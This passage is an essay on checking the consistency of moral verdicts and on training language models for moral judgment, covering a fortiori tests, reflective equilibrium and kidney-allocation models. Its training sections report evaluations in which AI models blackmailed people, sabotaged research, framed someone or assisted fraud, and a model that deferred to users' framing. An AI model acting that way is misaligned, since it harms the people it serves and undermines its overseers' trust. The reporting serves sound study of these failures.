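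Factors that come in degrees allow a finer test. Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven statements containing increasing amounts of some feature that should make an option better. Models chose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pair. If the feature consistently matters to a model, it should choose statements higher on the ladder more often. The best models scored 70% to 80% for coherence, while a model without the further training that turns it into a chatbot scored 10%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to chance. If a model would choose two neighbouring statements 50% and 55% of the time in the long run, 20 comparisons for each would put them in the wrong order almost a third of the time.

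The strongest evidence would combine changes to the case with changes inside the model. We could add a timely warning to a story about a broken promise, then return to the original story and strengthen the model's internal representation of a warning. If both changes move the verdict towards "permissible", and altering an unrelated representation does not, the verdict probably depends on the warning. Cho and colleagues ran a similar control, checking that reversing their value directions left ratings of animals' sizes unchanged. Using both methods helps because they can go wrong in different ways. Rewriting a story may add an unintended cue, while an internal direction may represent something broader than a warning.

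Outside researchers can make these internal changes only to models whose weights are public. With other models, they must rely on answers to carefully varied cases. They should write new cases, because a model may have learned published ones along with the reasons philosophers gave for their verdicts.

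## What to change when a verdict fails a test

Suppose someone condemns case B, in which the promise-breaker gave warning but made money, and permits case X, in which the promise-breaker also made money but gave no warning and caused a serious loss. This violates the a fortiori constraint, because X is worse than B in two ways and better in none. But the violation doesn't show which verdict is wrong.

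She could reverse one of the verdicts, or look for a relevant difference that the four factors leave out. For example, the friend in X may have said that the promise no longer mattered. She could also amend the principle behind the test, that a serious loss always counts against breaking a promise. If a program produced the verdicts, its developers could also retrain it.

If she condemns X, she changes one verdict, but if she still permits X and permits B as well, she must permit all 16 possible cases. That is a good reason to condemn X, though it doesn't prove that her original verdict was wrong. The friend's remark would let her keep both verdicts, but a similar remark should then count in other cases too.

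Retraining can have side effects. The small network that learned from A, B and C failed the a fortiori test because it counted a serious loss in the act's favour. To repair it, we can add a version of B with a serious loss to the training cases, label it "impermissible" and continue the same training procedure. The weight for a serious loss falls from 1 to 0, and the network passes. The weight for making money also changes, from −2 to −3, while the weights for preventing an injury and for a warning both stay at 1.

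But the repair also changes the verdict on someone who prevents an injury, gives warning, causes a serious loss and makes money. The network used to classify this as permissible (1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1) and now classifies it as impermissible (1 + 1 + 0 − 3 = −1). The precedents don't settle that case, and nobody decided to change its verdict. After retraining a system, we should recheck the verdicts we didn't mean to change.

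### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method for resolving conflicts between verdicts and principles is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Nelson Goodman had described a similar procedure for inductive reasoning in 1955. In ethics, it works roughly as follows:

1. Collect considered judgments about cases, leaving out any that people made in haste or anger, or with something to gain.
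2. Look for principles that would explain these judgments.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise whichever seems less credible on reflection.
4. Repeat until the principles and judgments fit together.

For example, the principle "breaking a promise for gain is wrong" implies that Sam acted wrongly when he earned £200 by mending a balcony railing instead of keeping a promise to his neighbour. If we then learn that the railing was about to give way, we may be more confident that Sam acted permissibly than that the principle is correct, so we add an exception for preventing an injury. But this exception would also excuse someone who broke a promise and missed a dying parent's last hours because they were paid to prevent a grazed knee. If we can't accept that, we might limit the exception to serious injuries and look for further problems.

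In a wider version of the method, we also consider rival moral theories and relevant facts, such as what psychologists have found about our intuitions. This makes it harder to reach an equilibrium just by making our prejudices consistent. But two people who start with different judgments may still end with different principles, and Rawls set aside the question of whether everyone would reach the same ones.

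The method may also require larger changes than its users expect. Brand Ballard (2003), in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, observes that biomedical ethicists often assume common morality is largely consistent. If it isn't, applying the method properly may mean giving up some widely shared moral views.

### Comparing cases without a principle

Reflective equilibrium requires someone to state principles. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe another method, moral consistency reasoning, which resolves conflicts by comparing two cases directly. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo 2019) discusses their main example. During the Nazi occupation of Norway, the resistance fighter Jan Baalsrud collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The mother feared that the Nazis would murder her family and others in the community for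 helping him, so she reluctantly decided to hand him over. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of that family surrendering Marius repelled her. She could find no relevant difference between the cases, so she decided to help Jan.

Her first two responses did not contradict each other, because they were about different people. Campbell and Kumar call such responses practically inconsistent, meaning they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. The responses become logically inconsistent only if she also believes that the cases are relevantly alike and that like cases deserve the same verdict.

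Paulo sets out the process in five steps, using an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer:

1. A person responds quickly to two cases. They think it wrong to let a child drown in a nearby pond to save a new suit, but acceptable to buy luxuries with money that could feed a starving child abroad.
2. They notice that the cases are similar and look for a difference, such as distance.
3. They consult their intuitions about whether distance matters. If it doesn't seem to, they feel the inconsistency and want to resolve it.
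4. They either revise the less credible response or propose another difference, such as the fact that many other people could help the starving child.
5. They test that difference on a new case. Singer imagined other people standing around the pond and doing nothing. If you must still save the child, the presence of others does not explain the original responses, and the search starts again.

These steps don't determine which response should change. The mother could have concluded that the Oslo family would have to surrender Marius too. Thinking of her son may have corrected a tendency to undervalue a stranger's life, but it may also have drawn her attention away from the neighbours she was putting at risk. She could have checked by imagining Marius as a neighbour of the family sheltering the fugitive.

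The order of cases can also affect people's verdicts. People who first judge it wrong to push the man off the footbridge are more likely to condemn turning the trolley as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sensitivity to order a lapse of clear thinking that even professional philosophers are prone to. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, suggest that people are instead trying to treat like cases alike. Both descriptions may be right. Extending a verdict to a similar case is a kind of reasoning, but if someone would have judged both cases differently in the reverse order, the outcome is arbitrary. It would be better to look at all the cases before judging any of them.

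Paulo also points out that moral consistency reasoning begins only when verdicts conflict. He thinks we need analogies and more abstract norms for a new kind of case, on which nobody has a verdict yet.

### Contrast cases

Guarini's contrast-case method tests a verdict by comparing the case with a similar one that received the opposite verdict. If the difference between the cases doesn't justify opposite verdicts, one of the verdicts should change.

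In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) considers someone who permits disconnecting the violinist but condemns abortion after rape. This person thinks the first act lets someone die and the second kills. They must either claim that this difference justifies opposite verdicts or revise one of the verdicts. If they also think killing in self-defence is permissible, they already accept that something can outweigh the objection to killing, and they need to explain why escaping a burden imposed by force does not.

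A more extreme case can help settle a doubt. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Jack is unsure whether he was right to break a promise he should never have made. Someone could reassure him with a more extreme example, such as a promise to help with a murder. However, a particularist could object that a feature may matter in one pair of cases and not in another, so each comparison is only evidence about the next.

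Guarini calls the requirement behind such arguments procedural coherence. Anyone who accepts that two cases are morally similar must treat them alike or cite a difference that justifies treating them differently. He doubts that people can aim for much more. With 100 cases, there are about a million comparisons of the form "case 1 is more like case 2 than case 3". Checking just 100 of these comparisons for consistency by trying every combination of true and false would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, steps, and the universe is only about 10¹⁷ seconds old.

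This is a good argument about conscious reflection, but computers don't have to try every combination. A program could treat each statement as ranking one distance above another and look for cycles in the ranking, which is quick even with a million statements. Guarini's other point also applies to programs. Someone who has to revise a verdict learns little from being told that one set of verdicts is more coherent than another. It would be more useful to know which similar case conflicts with the verdict and why the apparent differences don't matter.

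### Can a firm intuition overrule a principle?

Many philosophers would give up a principle rather than a firm verdict on a case. Paulo quotes Frances Kamm's advice not to dismiss such verdicts as errors because they conflict with a simple principle. She recommends looking for a different principle that accounts for all of them. Jeff McMahan similarly presumes that deeply and widely held intuitions are reliable.

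The best argument for this view is that we need some way to discover that a principle is false. In a 2015 experiment that Kumar and May describe, people tended to agree strongly that we should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives in life-or-death situations. They became less confident in this principle after reading about Transplant, an imaginary case in which someone kills one person to provide organs for five patients. That seems sensible, because it is hard to see what could count against the principle if verdicts on cases could not.

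An intuition can be firm for reasons unrelated to whether it is true, and the person who has it may be unable to tell. Kumar and May cite an experiment in which people who read an evolutionary argument meant to explain away our automatic aversion to incest then tended to find sex between consenting adult siblings more acceptable. If firmness were enough to protect an intuition, such an argument could never count against a firm one. A general principle also makes us consider people we would otherwise overlook, because it applies to them as well as to our friends.

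But principles can protect prejudices too. Kumar and May point out that people can read a principle strictly to condemn what they already dislike and loosely to excuse what they want to do, or choose whichever principle suits them. They also think many people became more accepting of homosexuality after learning that a friend or relative they admired was gay. If so, a verdict about one person helped to overturn a general belief.

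When an intuition about a case conflicts with a principle, sometimes the intuition should be revised and sometimes the principle should. A firm intuition deserves more weight if it survives changes in wording and order, if people with different interests share it, and if the best explanation of why we have it would not explain a false intuition equally well. A principle deserves more weight if it explains many verdicts that we have independent reason to trust.

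The verdict on Transplant may be weaker evidence against the principle than it seems. In real life, killing patients for their organs would make people afraid of hospitals and might cause more deaths than it prevented. Even if the story includes the assumption that nobody will find out, readers may not believe it, just as many of the students who read about Julie and Mark did not believe that what the pair did was harmless.

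### Rewarding a model for good arguments

A person can change one verdict on reflection, but training can alter how a language model responds to many cases at once. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on the 156 dilemmas from classic novels that had passed their checks with the solver Z3. They expected that rewarding good arguments would improve its moral judgment. They presented each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts. Training worked as follows:

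1. The model wrote eight answers to a prompt, arguing from the assigned framework.
2. The same model compared every pair of answers in both orders, making 56 comparisons, and chose the better argument each time. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. Answers that did well in these comparisons received a higher reward, with a penalty for being longer than the others.
4. Training made highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward applied only to the final answers, not to the reasoning that the model wrote before them.

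The researchers then tested the model on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice and 709 fables. For comparison, they gave the untrained model four examples of good answers in its prompt. The table gives percentages.

| Result | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options were reordered | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
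| Sided with the narrator | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | No comparable result |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to order, but did not improve its judgment on the other measures. One reason is that the reward never depended on whether a verdict was right. When the model compared arguments, it favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured. These words became much more common during training, while words such as "because" and "though" became rarer.

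De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may rely on whatever premise is easiest to find, often the user's account of the situation. They have not tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results with four examples. Those examples made the model the most decisive and least sensitive to order, but also by far the most likely to accept the user's framing.

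Training made the model more consistent in the kind of task the reward covered, but not in general. The model sided with whichever party to a dispute was telling the story, which is inconsistent unless neither party did anything wrong, and training hardly reduced this. When the model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

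The researchers also trained two variants, one that applied the reward to the written reasoning as well and one that used artificial dilemmas instead of literary ones. Both became about as insensitive to order as the main version, but they sided with the narrator more often, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a lower rate of order effects does not show better judgment, but weaker evidence that the training made the model's moral judgment worse. The drop on fables was only 3.1 points, and choosing a fable's moral from five options partly tests reading comprehension. The researchers also used only one small model and trained each version once.

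### Training on cases and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared training on examples of good behaviour with training on examples that also explained it. Its three tests gave a model the chance to achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These tests measure behaviour rather than verdicts, but they show how far a lesson from one set of cases carries over to others.

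Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 cases that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers to such cases, using instructions that encouraged the model to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of cases, but it discussed its values and reasons more often in the second. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

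A very different set of examples, called "difficult advice", produced the same improvement as the largest set of test-like cases with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant never had to resist temptation itself. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. As in the welfare-benefit experiment, the content of the training cases mattered more than their number.

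All these examples were cases, and the best ones included reasons, so the results don't show that reasons teach better than cases. The quality of the advice also mattered. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no new training. The unrevised advice probably contained reasons too, so including an explanation can't by itself account for the improvement.

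In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The Anthropic researchers had a standard for the conclusions. They selected answers in which the assistant behaved well, or had Claude revise them to fit the constitution. This is an important difference from the work of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who also trained a model on moral arguments and whose results may seem to conflict with these. In the DeepMind experiment, a persuasive argument for a bad verdict could earn a high reward. Training on reasons is therefore likely to help only if someone also checks the conclusions those reasons support. Any mistake in the constitution could also spread to the model.

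Training directly on test-like cases can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their methods work, and most of their experiments used older models. They say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in high-stakes scenarios, so developers have not solved the wider problem.

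OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, also explains many of its rules and calls for judgment where they don't settle a case. This is reasonable, since it is hard to list every exception in advance. But good judgment is harder to check than compliance with an explicit instruction, so tests on unfamiliar cases become more important.

### Correcting learned verdicts about kidneys

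We may not want to discard everything a system has learned from people because some of their verdicts were mistaken. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a way to correct the mistakes. They describe a transplant surgeon who had to decide at 3 a.m., half asleep and with no time to read patients' charts, which patient would receive a kidney. A program could predict what the surgeon would decide in better conditions. The method has six steps:

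1. **Gather features.** Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. **Edit the list.** Clarify vague answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists consider relevant.
3. **Test the list.** Ask new participants whether they agree with it, and revise it if necessary.
4. **Create conflicts.** Describe pairs of patients in which some features favour one patient and some favour the other. Participants choose a patient or flip a coin, which shows which differences they consider too small to matter.
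5. **Build a model.** Use machine learning to find out which features affect each person's choices and how they interact, then test the model's predictions on new pairs.
6. **Correct the model.** Estimate what the person would choose if they were informed, unconfused and unbiased.

In early surveys, most participants agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. They disagreed about criminal records and dependent children. In the fourth step, researchers have to choose the most informative conflicts because there are too many to test. If each of ten features can favour one patient, the other or neither, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns.

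GenEth also learns from ethicists' verdicts on cases, but it treats those verdicts as correct. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would instead use further experiments to estimate how errors affect people's choices. To measure ignorance, researchers could give participants different amounts of information. To measure confusion, they could describe patients by three, six or nine features and see whether any feature's importance changes. To reduce bias, they could leave out race and similar facts, then check whether other details, such as a postcode, still put one group at a disadvantage.

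For example, suppose a surgeon's choices fit a model that gives 3 points to the more urgent patient and 1 point for every ten extra years of life expectancy, and subtracts 2 points for smoking. Patient A is more urgent but smokes, so A scores 3 − 2 = 1. Patient B would live 20 years longer and scores 2, so the model predicts that the surgeon will choose B. Suppose experiments then show that she would subtract only half a point if she knew that smoking had not caused the disease. With that correction, A scores 2.5 and the model recommends A. The other weights, which were also fitted to her choices, stay the same.

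Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that real considerations rarely have fixed weights like these. Having five children might favour a patient, but not if the patient has abused them. This makes it hard to correct for confusion, because if someone gives a feature more weight when they see more facts, they may be overwhelmed, or the extra facts may have made the feature more important.

The correction for bias depends on agreement about which features are irrelevant. It works best for race and religion, because most people already agree that these should not count. It can't settle whether a criminal record should count, because the participants disagree about that. It also would not remove a prejudice that nearly everyone endorsed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that even an ideal observer's verdict would only be evidence of what is right, and they have not yet tested all the proposed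 corrections.

They would leave the decision to the surgeon. If the program's verdict differed from hers, she would have a reason to think again or, if there was time, to consult an ethics committee. They say that agreement would justify greater confidence, but the increase should be limited, because a program trained on her own choices will repeat any of her mistakes that the corrections miss.
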